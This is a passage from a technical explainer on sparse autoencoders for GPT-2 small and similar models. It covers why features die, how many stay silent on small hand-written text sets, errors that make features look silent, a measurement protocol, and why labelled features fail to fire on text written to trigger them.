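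Ghost gradients didn't revive features that had died because of a large offset either. Simon and colleagues haven't established why, but they suspect that the exponential of a very negative pre-activation is too small to give a useful gradient.

Mean-centering removes the offset by setting b_pre, before training starts, to the average activation or to the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled vectors. With centering, the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 fell from 98% to under 5%. Centering doesn't prevent deaths caused by an L1 penalty that is too strong, and it wasn't enough for Evo1.

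Both public GPT-2 releases, Bloom's and Gao et al.'s, already had this protection because they started b_pre at the geometric median. A low γ therefore explains why GPT-2 is an easy model to work with, but it doesn't fully explain the low death rates in these autoencoders.

### Why Bloom's early layers have so many dead features

The "near zero on GPT-2" figure comes from an autoencoder that Simon and colleagues trained on layer 6. Bloom's layer 6 also has almost no dead features, so the two studies agree where they overlap, although about 20% of the features in Bloom's layers 0 and 2 are dead.

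The early layers themselves seem to be the problem. The autoencoders also differ in design, as one is TopK with 8,192 features and the other is ReLU with 24,576, but this probably isn't the main reason. The ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained on layer 8 for comparison, with four rounds of resampling, generally had few dead features too.

The offset is an unlikely cause, because Bloom's autoencoders started out centred. When Simon and colleagues centred untrained autoencoders for GPT-2's layers, 0% of features were dead in every layer they surveyed. They left out layer 0, which holds only the embeddings (the vectors for each token and its position), but in layers 1 to 3 the dead features could probably fire at first and stopped during training. The ghost-gradient bug helps to explain why they didn't recover. But the bug was present at every layer, so it can't explain why so many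 more features died in the early ones.

One possible explanation is the L1 penalty. Bloom used the same coefficient, 0.00008, for all twelve layers, although GPT-2's activations get larger with depth. Georg Lang pointed out to him that this could make the penalty relatively stronger in the early layers. If the activations double in size, the squared error quadruples, while the L1 penalty only doubles. The Stable Diffusion experiment shows that a strong penalty can kill features in a ReLU autoencoder.

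No one has tested this on Bloom's autoencoders, and it depends on how his code scales the squared error. One commenter on Bloom's post understood the code to divide the error by the variance of the activations. In that case, doubling the activations would double the penalty but leave the error term unchanged, so the pressure would be strongest in the later layers. Another commenter quoted a line that divides the error by the length of the centred activation vector. Doubling the activations would then double both terms and leave their balance unchanged.

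Bloom's published statistics don't fit the explanation very well either. The L1 loss, which reflects the total activation per token, is nine times larger at layer 1 than at layer 0, and larger again at layer 2. If small activations were the main cause, layer 0 should have far more dead features than layer 2, but the two layers have the same share.

Another possibility is that the early layers need fewer than 24,576 features. At layer 0, an average of 12 active features account for 99% of the variance, whereas at layer 9 an average of 71 account for 92%. Bloom came to think that the smaller width kept deaths low in the later layers. If so, the early layers plausibly have more features than they need, but this too is a conjecture.

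Retraining layer 2 with the corrected ghost gradients would help distinguish these explanations. If the penalty is killing features, a smaller coefficient should keep more of them alive at the same width. If the autoencoder has surplus features, reducing its width should lower the share that die, even at the same penalty.

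## How many features stay silent on a set of hand-written texts?

Nobody seems to have published the share of GPT-2 small's features that stay silent on hand-written texts. The closest published count uses 600 Python snippets generated from templates, on which 985 of the 24,576 features in Bloom's layer 6 autoencoder, or 4%, were not active. Hand-written test sets are usually much shorter, so many more features should stay silent. For 70 sentences of 12 tokens each, the published statistics for layer 8 suggest a share between about 40% and 85%. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the firing rates are distributed.

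### The most features one sentence can activate

The sentence "My sister left her umbrella on the train again this morning." is about 12 tokens long. At layer 8 of Bloom's release, an average of 65.5 features fire on each token, so the sentence should produce about 12 × 65.5 = 786 firings. If every firing came from a different feature, 3.2% of the autoencoder's features would fire. At least 96.8% therefore stay silent, whatever the sentence is about.

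A text of n tokens can activate at most about n × L0 different features. This limit is approximate for Bloom's autoencoders, because L0 is an average over web text and an unusual sentence can exceed it. A TopK autoencoder has a strict limit of n × k, because no token can activate more than k features.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Most features that 12 tokens can activate | Smallest share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
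| Bloom, layer 0 | 12.2 | 147 | 99.4% |
| Bloom, layer 4 | 33.1 | 398 | 98.4% |
| Bloom, layer 8 | 65.5 | 786 | 96.8% |
| OpenAI 32K, k = 32 | 32 | 384 | 98.8% |
| OpenAI 128K, k = 32 | 32 | 384 | 99.7% |

The share of features that stay silent depends more on the number of features in the autoencoder than on anything about the text. A 12-token sentence could activate at most 55% of the 768 features in the smallest autoencoder of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and at most 0.5% of the 98,304 features in the largest.

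The true number of active features is below the ceiling because many firings come from the same few features. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens would account for about five firings in the sentence.

At layer 8, the ceiling on how many features can have fired reaches all 24,576 after 375 tokens, or about 31 short sentences. Beyond that point it no longer implies that any feature stayed silent, so estimating the number of silent features on a larger set requires the firing rates.

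### The chance that one feature stays silent

A feature that fires on a share p of tokens stays silent on N independent tokens of similar text with probability (1 − p)^N, the formula behind the rule of three. Seventy sentences of 12 tokens give N = 840. The table compares that set with sets of one, 1,000 and about 8,300 sentences.

| Firing rate p | 12 tokens | 840 tokens | 12,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
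|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 43% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% | 37% |

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives a rule of thumb that places most features in a healthy autoencoder between the 1-in-1,000 row and the last row. A working feature in that range has a 43% to 99% chance of staying silent on 70 sentences.

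Writing more sentences reduces the number of silent features only slowly. It would take about 69,300 tokens, or nearly 5,800 sentences, to give a feature at the bottom of the range a 50% chance of firing at least once.

### From one feature to the whole autoencoder

The expected share of silent features is the average of (1 − p)^N across the autoencoder's features, where p is a feature's firing rate per token and N is the number of tokens. L0 alone gives a lower bound on this share because it determines the average firing rate. At layer 8 that average is one token in 375, so if every feature fired at that rate, 11% would be expected to stay silent on 840 tokens. Real firing rates are very uneven, which can only raise the share, because extra firings by frequent features don't make rare ones fire.

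The minimum share of silent features is much higher in the early layers. At layer 2, L0 is 18.8 and 20% of the features are dead. The live features fire on one token in 1,046 on average, so by the same reasoning at least 45% of them should be silent. Including the dead features raises the minimum for the whole layer to 56%.

Estimating how many features stay silent, rather than just setting a floor, requires the shape of the distribution of firing rates. If the logarithms of the firing rates at Bloom's layer 8 follow a bell-shaped curve, L0 determines the curve's spread for any chosen median, because the average rate must still be one in 375. The table shows how many features should stay silent on 840 tokens for three medians. Its last column assumes that each feature fires on an average of three tokens in any sentence where it fires.

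| Median firing rate | Silent, independent tokens | Silent, three firings per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 66% |
| 1 in 3,160 | 63% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 85% |

The top row is probably the closest. All three curves put 4 to 5% of features above one firing per 100 tokens, whereas Bloom saw very few features that dense. If there are fewer of them, features with moderate rates must supply more of the 65.5 firings per token, and those are the features that 840 tokens are likely to activate. An average of one in 375 is also hard to reconcile with most features lying far below one in 1,000. (Bloom does say that the healthy range varies with the model and the size of the autoencoder.)

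A reasonable working figure is that about two thirds of layer 8 features stay silent on 70 short sentences, nearly all of them live.

### When the assumptions fail

A feature's firings tend to cluster, as the chess feature's do, which makes silence more likely. If a feature fires an average of m times in each sentence where it fires at all, its chance of silence rises to about e^(−Np/m). For a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, an m of 3 raises that chance from the 43% in the earlier table to 76%. Seventy separate sentences still leave fewer features silent than one passage of 840 tokens, which might stay on a single subject.

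The number of silent features also depends on the subjects of the texts. Bloom's firing rates come from OpenWebText, which is mostly English prose. If ten of the 70 texts are Python code, features for Python syntax will fire much more often than their published rates, while features for subjects the writer didn't think of will fire less often. The second effect should be larger for most sets written around a few themes, because those themes can cover only a small part of the subjects found on web pages.

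Whether a feature stays silent can depend on a single word in the texts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature labelled as cryptographic keys in Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder. It was active on 45 of their 300 prompts, and 45 of the prompts mentioned "the keys". Their program could insert any of eight objects, including "the keys", "a book" and "the ball". If they had left "the keys" off the list, the feature would probably have been silent on the entire set.

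Short sentences may also silence features that fire often in a corpus of long passages. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a "repetition" feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that fires on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive sequences such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation. At that rate, the formula gives a chance of about one in 10⁸¹ that the feature stays silent on 840 tokens. But 70 ordinary sentences may contain no repetitive sequences, so the feature might fire rarely or not at all. The densest feature in the same autoencoders becomes more active later in the context, so it also has less chance to fire when every text ends after 12 tokens.

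### The Python snippets

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped features by the words that occur near their activations. Their main corpus had 78,749 tokens of generated text in 13 styles, including Bash commands, web addresses, emails and short passages of Japanese. To check that the groups didn't depend on this mixture, they generated a second corpus of 600 Python snippets from 33 templates, with between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens in total. The count of 23,591 active features and 985 silent ones comes from this second corpus.

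With layer 6's L0 of 49.7 and the same three medians, the calculation gives a range of nearly 0% to about 42% silent for ordinary web text of that length. The 4% is within this range, so it doesn't contradict the method. But it is surprisingly low for such narrow material, because it would mean that 96% of the features fired on variations of 33 pieces of Python, including many for subjects that rarely come up in code.

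One possible reason is that the count is reported without a definition of "active". In their main experiment, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues kept only features that fired on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens. If the same rule defined "active", some of the 985 were not silent but fired too rarely to qualify. The total would then be even stranger, because nearly every feature would have had to fire on at least one Python token in 1,000.

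The main corpus also produced unusually high firing rates. Of the 2,048 features selected for analysis, 2,013 fired on at least 1% of tokens, the level above which Bloom considers a feature too dense. Those 2,013 make up 8% of all the features in the autoencoder. The templates repeat the same phrases, which would raise the rates of some features. The way the model was loaded could also have contributed, as explained below.

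### The indirect-object prompts

The prompts in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit were closer to short hand-written sentences. A program built each one from 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence patterns, to test whether GPT-2 could work out who receives something. In a typical prompt of this kind, John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The prompts were about 15 to 25 tokens long.

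The published results don't include the number of features that fired, but they show that at most about 96% stayed silent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared each feature's activations on the prompts GPT-2 got right with those on the prompts it got wrong, and about 96% of the features showed little or no difference (an effect size within ±0.2). The other 4%, or roughly 980 features, must have fired on at least one prompt, because a feature that never fired can't show a difference. The silent share could be much lower than 96%, since a feature that fires equally on both groups also shows no difference.

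A rough calculation suggests that most features were silent. The audit recorded only the last three tokens of each prompt, which typically cover the object and the word "to". Eight objects and four patterns give 32 endings, or 96 tokens. At 65.5 firings per token, that makes about 6,300 firings. Even if each came from a different feature, 74% of the autoencoder's features would be silent. This estimate ignores the names and places earlier in the prompt, which also affect the last tokens and would activate some further features.

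Anyone could replace these estimates with an exact count. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the full 300-row, 24,576-column table of activations, and a feature was silent on the recorded tokens if its column contains only zeros. The count would still treat as silent any features that fired only on the names or places, because the table leaves out at least 80% of each prompt.

### Seventy texts in seven categories

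*a peek inside the black box part 1*, an exploratory replication written for LessWrong, uses 70 texts, the same number considered here. Its anonymous author assembled ten texts in each of seven categories (Python, mathematics, web addresses, social media posts, formal prose, conversation and non-English text) and ran them through Bloom's autoencoders at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. The author describes the work as a learning exercise and calls the texts synthetic, so they aren't purely hand-written.

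The post doesn't report how many features stayed silent. The author was looking for "specialist" features, which activate on one category of text but not the others. For each category, the author took the five features with the highest peak activation and counted the texts on which each exceeded 5.0. This test covered at most 35 features per layer, leaving more than 24,500 unexamined.

The most widespread feature at layer 6 was active on about 98% of the texts. At layer 11, the most widespread feature was active on only about 87%, so it was silent on about nine of the 70 texts.

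The follow-up, *a black box made less opaque part 2*, used 241 sets of matched texts that expressed the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "eight minus three" and "three less than eight". Most specialists from the original 70 texts responded only weakly to the new ones. Feature 7,029 was the strongest specialist for simple sums written in symbols, while the versions written in words shared a different one, feature 4,163.

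The author also used cosine similarity to compare the activations of all 24,576 features between groups of texts. It is 1 when two groups activate the same features in the same proportions and 0 when they have no active features in common. Groups on the same topic in different forms scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.14 for groups on different topics. This suggests that a text on a new topic activates more new features than a reworded version of an old text. If so, 70 texts in seven categories would leave more features silent than 70 texts on 70 topics. But cosine similarity gives most weight to strong activations, so the comparison is weaker evidence about features that activate weakly.

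### Errors that make features look silent

The LessWrong threshold of 5.0 is useful for finding strong specialists but would badly distort a count of silent features. Peak activation in the 70 texts was about 13 at layer 6 and 37 at layer 11, so the threshold excludes activations below 38% of the peak at layer 6 but only those below 14% at layer 11. Layer 6 would therefore appear to have more silent features, even if its features fired just as often as those at layer 11.

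Such a threshold can miss features that help separate GPT-2's failures from its successes. In the indirect-object audit, nine of the ten features that did this best had average activations of 1.3 or less on the failed prompts. With a threshold of 5.0 on the recorded averages, most or all of these nine would have counted as silent.

A threshold of zero has a drawback too, because some weak activations are noise. Gao and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-2 small that marks the first token of a passage, where its activation is typically about 14.7. It also fires much more weakly on other tokens, for an overall firing rate of about 30%. They found no meaning in the weaker activations and suspect interference.

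Padding can make a feature that fired look silent when the code averages activations over a text. Programs often add filler tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Suppose a feature has an activation of 12 on one token of an eight-token text and zero on the rest. Its average is 1.5, but if the text is padded to 32 tokens and the average includes the filler, it drops to 0.375. Any threshold between these values would then count the feature as silent. The LessWrong author made this mistake at first and found almost no specialists. After excluding the filler, the author found them in five of the seven categories at layer 6 and in all seven by layer 10.

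The remaining specialists were missing because of a second mistake, averaging GPT-2's vectors over the text before passing the result through the autoencoder. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature's pre-activation on the average vector is the average of its pre-activations on the separate tokens. If these are +0.6 on one token and −2 on each of the other three, the feature fires on the text, but the average is −1.35 and the feature looks silent. Averaging can't make a silent feature look active, because an average can't be positive unless at least one of the numbers is. The error is worse in a TopK autoencoder, because the whole text becomes one vector, which can activate no more than k features.

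Reading activations from the wrong place can raise or lower the count of silent features. Neuronpedia lists the location for each of Bloom's autoencoders, such as "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" for layer 0, where "pre" means the input to the block. The residual stream after the block also has 768 numbers per token, so the autoencoder will run on it without an error and return activations that look plausible.

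How the model is loaded can also change the results. TransformerLens, a library for reading a model's internal activations, by default adjusts GPT-2's weights so that the 768 numbers in each vector average to zero. GPT-2's predictions stay the same, because each block subtracts this average anyway, but the autoencoder reads the vector directly. Bloom's tutorial uses TransformerLens, so his autoencoders presumably need the adjusted vectors. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues loaded GPT-2 from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which doesn't make this adjustment, and they don't mention correcting for it. This might explain some of their high firing rates. A newer autoencoder may need the opposite setting from Bloom's, since Decode Research says in *training saes*, its documentation for a library that trains and loads autoencoders, that turning the adjustment off is often best.

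The first position in a text can make silent features appear to fire. In a Hugging Face question titled *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi listed how many features exceeded an activation of 1 on each token of a text. The model was Gemma 2 9B, which is much larger than GPT-2, and the autoencoder had about 16,000 features. On the first token, 5,245 features exceeded that threshold, while most later tokens had between 60 and 150. Counting the first position would make about a third of the autoencoder look active. No comparable count is available for GPT-2 small, but its first-token feature shows that the first position is unusual there too.

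Dropping the first token affects hand-written sentences more than long passages, because it removes 8% of a 12-token sentence but less than 1% of a 128-token passage. It is better to put GPT-2's start-of-text marker before each sentence and drop the marker instead, so that all 12 real tokens count.

### A protocol for measuring the rate

The measurement takes minutes on a laptop. Most of the effort goes into checking that the zeros are real and working out how many to expect.

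1. Write the texts before looking at any activations, and record the number of texts, the number of tokens and how the subjects were chosen. If a language model helped to write them, say so.

2. Load GPT-2 with the settings used to train the autoencoder, and read the stream at the listed location. Then check the setup on a few hundred passages of OpenWebText. For Bloom's layer 8, about 65.5 features should fire per token, and the reconstruction should account for about 92.6% of the variance. If either figure is far off, fix the setup before counting anything.

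3. Encode every token separately. Exclude padding and the start-of-text marker, and keep each feature's highest activation in each text. An average isn't needed at any stage.

4. Count a feature as silent if its highest activation over the whole set is zero. Repeat the count with one or two higher thresholds to see how much depends on weak firings, choosing them as a share of each feature's own peak in the corpus so that layers can be compared.

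5. Separate the dead features from the live ones. *Less is Enough* (2026), which is about generating varied training data, defines missing features as those that at least one text in a reference set activates but no generated text does. Here the reference could be several million tokens of OpenWebText. The result is two figures, one for features silent on both sets and one for features that fired on the reference but not on the hand-written texts.

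6. Draw 70 random excerpts from OpenWebText with the same lengths as the hand-written texts, count the silent features, and repeat this a hundred times. Start each excerpt at the beginning of a sentence and run it without the text that came before, so that GPT-2 has equally little context in both cases. Any silence on the hand-written set beyond the range of these draws comes from the choice of texts, because the excerpts already allow for the set's small size and for the clustering of firings.

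7. Plot the share of silent features against the number of texts, adding the texts in many random orders. If the curve is still falling steeply at 70, more texts would activate many more features. When estimating the uncertainty, resample whole texts instead of tokens, since tokens from the same sentence aren't independent.

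## Why does a live feature stay silent on a text written to trigger it?

Chance can usually explain why a feature stays silent on unrelated text, but not why it stays silent on text written to trigger it. A feature labelled "chess" may fire on only one token in 10,000 of web text, but it should fire on "She moved her rook to the seventh rank." If it doesn't, the label may be wrong, the sentence may lack the context or exact tokens the feature responds to, or other features may be firing in its place. The autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept.

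### Labels that are too broad or wrong

Most of these tests, like generation scoring, use text written to match the feature's label. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, prompts for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that clearly match a feature's description. If the description is wrong, even sentences that match it well will fail to activate the feature. The "did not" feature in Bloom's layer 7 autoencoder is labelled more broadly as negation, so it would probably stay silent on a dozen good examples of negation if none contained "did not".

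Labels for features that respond to names can also be too broad. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained autoencoders on parts of GPT-2 small's attention heads. In one head, they found a feature for a single name and another for 23 of the 216 names in their prompts. The label "people's names" would fit every example that activates either feature, but most names wouldn't trigger either one.

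A label can also describe the wrong property. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on text about the space shuttle. It activates more weakly on "shuttle" in a passage that isn't about space and on "enterprise" in a passage about the aircraft carrier. The feature seems to respond to particular words at least as much as to the subject. Someone who saw only the strongest examples might test it with a sentence about astronauts docking at a space station and find that it stays silent.

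Some pipelines now try to screen out such cases. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model compares each label with the feature's activating examples and marks down labels that are vague or cover unrelated meanings.

### Testing a feature without its label

When a feature stays silent on a text written from its label, either the label or the feature may be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two by not using the label. They searched 2 million tokens for passages that activated each feature, then kept the ten strongest examples and five sampled from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Each example contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side.

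GPT-4.1-mini read the 15 excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts with the same traits. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fired. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model an automatically written label, and the texts then triggered the feature less often. They think this happened because some labels were too general or imprecise.

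Their most detailed results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 met their conditions for inclusion. Most of these fired reliably. But among the 1,347 features with label scores of 0.9 or more, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with 0.2 or less and 8 that didn't fire on any of their ten texts.

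Ten texts give only a rough measurement of a feature's sensitivity. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would still fire on five or fewer of them about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. The same feature would fire on two or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

The language model might also have written bad texts. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human judges several activating examples for a feature with a high label score, along with one new text whose source the judges didn't know, and asked how similar the new text was. The judges rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to trigger the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 true activating examples. In a sample of 24, that gap is about one text. They rated only one of the 62 failing texts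 unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't approving every text.

At least one of the judges was also an author of the study, though the blinding limits how much that could matter. More importantly, the judges could only compare what they noticed. Their judgements make it unlikely that bad writing caused most of the failures, but they don't show what the texts lacked.

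Rare features were no less sensitive than common ones in this sample, with a correlation of only −0.06 between sensitivity and firing rate. Sensitivity did fall with the size of the autoencoder. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million, so the share of texts that failed to trigger their feature roughly doubled. Reweighting the features to give each autoencoder the same mix of firing rates didn't change the result.

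Tian and colleagues tested Gemma and Pythia-160M, but not GPT-2. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers as GPT-2 small and the same 768 numbers per token. Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity on both models, in all seven designs compared, so the trend probably holds for GPT-2. The 6% figure is harder to apply to GPT-2. It comes from an autoencoder with about 40 times as many features as one of Bloom's, which suggests that his would do better. But Bloom's are plain ReLU autoencoders, and this design had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and was among the lowest on Pythia.

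### Missing context

For these results, Tian and colleagues excluded an average of 35% of the features in the smaller autoencoders, which had 4,000 to 65,000 each. In the larger set, they excluded 51% at 65,000 features and 79% at a million.

They excluded a feature if it had fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, or if it fired on fewer than 90% of its own examples once the text had been cut down to the short excerpts. The second test seems to account for most of the exclusions. At the largest size, an average of 2,278 out of 2,500 features per autoencoder reached the excerpt check, and only 485 passed.

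The excerpts contain the tokens on which the feature fired, so neither a wrong label nor poor writing can explain its silence. The most likely cause is missing context. A token could have up to 127 others before it in the original passage, but it had only ten in the excerpt. The ten tokens after it make no difference, because these models process text from left to right. A feature could fail the check and still fire on 80% of its excerpts, so the exclusions don't mean that most features never fire on short texts. But a hand-written sentence of 12 tokens provides even less context.

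Some features in GPT-2 depend on what came earlier in the text. OpenAI's feature for broken patterns won't fire on a surprising last word unless the text before it sets up a pattern to break. In the attention heads that detect repeated words, Makelov and colleagues found features for particular names that had already appeared in the prompt. Such a feature for "Sarah" would stay silent on "Sarah went home" because the name appears only once.

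Lack of context also explains some failures among the features that passed. In about 30% of the texts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature. Most of these texts still activated it, but they failed more often than texts with more preceding context. For three of the eight features with zero sensitivity, the texts may have failed because they opened with the target words.

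The closest available figures to GPT-2's are for Pythia-160M. In autoencoders with 65,000 features, Tian and colleagues excluded 37% of them for ReLU and 32% for TopK. At 16,000 features, the average over all seven designs was 58%, so the share doesn't rise steadily with size on this model. Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders are between these two sizes. If GPT-2 is similar to Pythia-160M, a third or more of the live features in Bloom's autoencoders would often stay silent on short excerpts from their own activating examples.

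### Exact tokens and spelling

Two texts can look equivalent to a reader but give the model different tokens. GPT-2 has one token for "short" with a space before it, as in the middle of a sentence, and another for "Short" at the beginning of a text. A feature can respond to only one of them.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two features at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both could easily be labelled "words beginning with L". A tester who tried "London", "Lisbon" and "Lima" would then conclude that the lower-case feature didn't work. Other features ignore case, such as one at layer 3 of the same model that fires on both "short" and "SHORT".

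### Absorption by a more specific feature

Layer 3 also has a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "s", which makes "starts with S" a natural label. But the feature doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A more specific feature, for "short", fires instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of what the general one represents.

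To check that the "short" feature carried the spelling information, they switched off one feature at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct first letter. On the token "short", this feature had a much larger effect than any other. They then removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", and the effect disappeared. This part is about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, which roughly makes up the difference.

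Absorption makes the activations sparser at no cost to the reconstruction. Let **a** be the direction for "starts with S" and **b** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model represents the word "short" as **a** + **b**, and an autoencoder can reconstruct this in two ways:

- With one feature for **a** and one for **b**, each has an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2.
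- With a single feature that writes (**a** + **b**)/√2, the activation is √2, or about 1.41.

A sparse autoencoder can represent "short" with two active features, a general one for words that start with S (direction **a**) and a specific one for "short" (direction **b**), or with a single "short" feature that writes **a** + **b**. Because every "short" starts with S, the single feature can safely include **a**. Using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty or, in a TopK autoencoder, frees one of the k places for another feature. But this works only if the general feature stays silent on "short". Training can achieve this by giving the general feature the encoder direction **a** − **b**. If **a** and **b** are perpendicular unit vectors, that direction scores 1 on **a** alone and 0 on **a** + **b**.

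Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. They then made one concept appear only when a more common one did. The feature for the common concept stayed silent whenever the rarer one appeared, while the other two features were unaffected. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the hierarchy causes absorption.

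"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0. The paper measures it using a simple classifier trained to read a token's first letter from the model's activations. The absorption rate is the share of tokens where the classifier is right, all the main features for that letter are silent, and one other feature clearly supplies the information. This probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several features supply the information together.

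*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, revised the measure to include such cases and partial absorption. The revised score measures absorption better, but it is less useful for identifying silent features because a partly absorbed feature can still fire.

Newer training methods reduce absorption substantially. On Gemma 2 2B, *C²R* (2026) reports an absorption score of 0.1985 for a BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.0590 for its own method at the recommended setting. A simpler method that keeps the features' directions closer to right angles scored almost as well, at 0.0606. A stronger setting of the new method lowered the score to 0.0425 but made reconstruction slightly worse. Among 26 features for first letters, the rarer ones were not absorbed significantly more often. But even an uncommon first letter is frequent compared with the subject of a typical GPT-2 feature, so this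 result is weak evidence about rarer features.

Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder design gives each feature several directions instead of one. On GPT-2, they report less absorption with this design than with standard autoencoders, but also a less accurate reconstruction. Standard GPT-2 autoencoders must therefore have some absorption.

### Concepts split between many features

A concept can also be split among several features, none of which covers all of it. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that responded to the names of months. The model arranges the months roughly in a ring, and a feature with a single direction can represent only a small part of a ring accurately. If the autoencoder uses one such feature at a time and the permitted error is already small, halving that error at least doubles the minimum number of features it needs. A feature labelled "months" from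 examples about March might therefore stay silent on a sentence about October.

With months, a tester could at least work out which feature covers which part of the calendar. Makelov and colleagues found a harder case in GPT-2 small, using indirect-object sentences like those described earlier. One property of these sentences, which of the two names comes first, has only two values. Yet their autoencoders often used ten or more features for it, each firing on a small set of prompts that barely overlapped with the others. The researchers saw no clear meaning in these sets, so a writer couldn't predict from a short label which prompts would trigger one of these features.

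Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or different data produced features more alike than chance would predict, so the splits weren't entirely random. Makelov and colleagues trained these autoencoders only on prompts for this one task, so the public releases may not split concepts the same way.

### Losing the TopK competition

In a TopK autoencoder such as OpenAI's, a small change of wording can push a feature out of the top k. Suppose k is 32 and a feature has the 31st highest score on a token, so it fires. If rewording the text raises two lower-scoring features above it, it falls to 33rd place and doesn't fire, even if its own score is unchanged.

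Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on GPT-2 small in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained their own TopK autoencoders on layer 8 and checked whether features that fired on a text also fired on paraphrases of it. The table gives the results for the features they call rare. Each value is an average over the settings of the other variable, with three training runs for each combination.

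| Setting | Sensitivity of "rare" features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

Even at k = 32, the value used in OpenAI's autoencoders, these features missed about a third of the paraphrases. Raising k made them less reliable, while changing the number of features had little effect. Common features, which fired on at least half of the sampled activations, stayed above 0.95 in the comparison the paper reports.

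Allowing more features to fire makes each one less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to scores lying closer together further down the ranking. At k = 32, the last feature selected was less than 0.01 ahead of the next one in about 10% of cases, compared with 54% at k = 128. When the gap is that small, a slight change in wording is enough to reorder them.

The margins support this explanation. Features that were barely in the top k on the original text went silent on 94.1% of paraphrases, while those with the largest margins went silent on 0.6%. When one feature that went silent was paired with one that didn't, the silent one had the smaller margin 73% of the time at layer 8, and between 75% and 85% of the time at six other layers. Competition from other features doesn't explain every case, because a feature can also stay in the top k with a negative score, which the ReLU turns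 into zero. Some features may also respond to a particular word or construction that the paraphrase removed, in which case they should not have fired.

These numbers don't describe a typical feature in the public releases. The "rare" features fired on 0.5% to 5% of the sampled activations, whereas the average feature in OpenAI's 32K autoencoder fires on about 0.1% of tokens. Huang and colleagues left features below 0.5% out of these averages because they had too little data on them. Their training runs were also short, at 10 million tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's autoencoders.

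Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect of L0, with sensitivity rising as more features were active. The frequency bands could explain part of the disagreement, because a higher k makes features fire more often on average, so the band from 0.5% to 5% contains different features at each setting. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, since sensitivity still fell from 0.650 to 0.585 when k and the number of features rose in proportion, from k = 32 with 3,072 features to k = 128 with 12,288. The two studies also used different test texts and mostly different kinds of autoencoder. Neither tested OpenAI's release, so the effect of k there is uncertain.

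Huang and colleagues recovered some of the lost sensitivity by adding a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competing features on paraphrases. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of the "rare" features by 8.8 percentage points and changed the reconstruction little.

### Concepts the autoencoder never isolated

Sometimes the feature a tester has in mind doesn't exist. The simplest reason is that the concept was too rare in the training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from image models. The training images contained very few birds with purple underparts, and the autoencoder didn't learn a dedicated feature for them. None of the four images retrieved with the best-matching feature showed such a bird.

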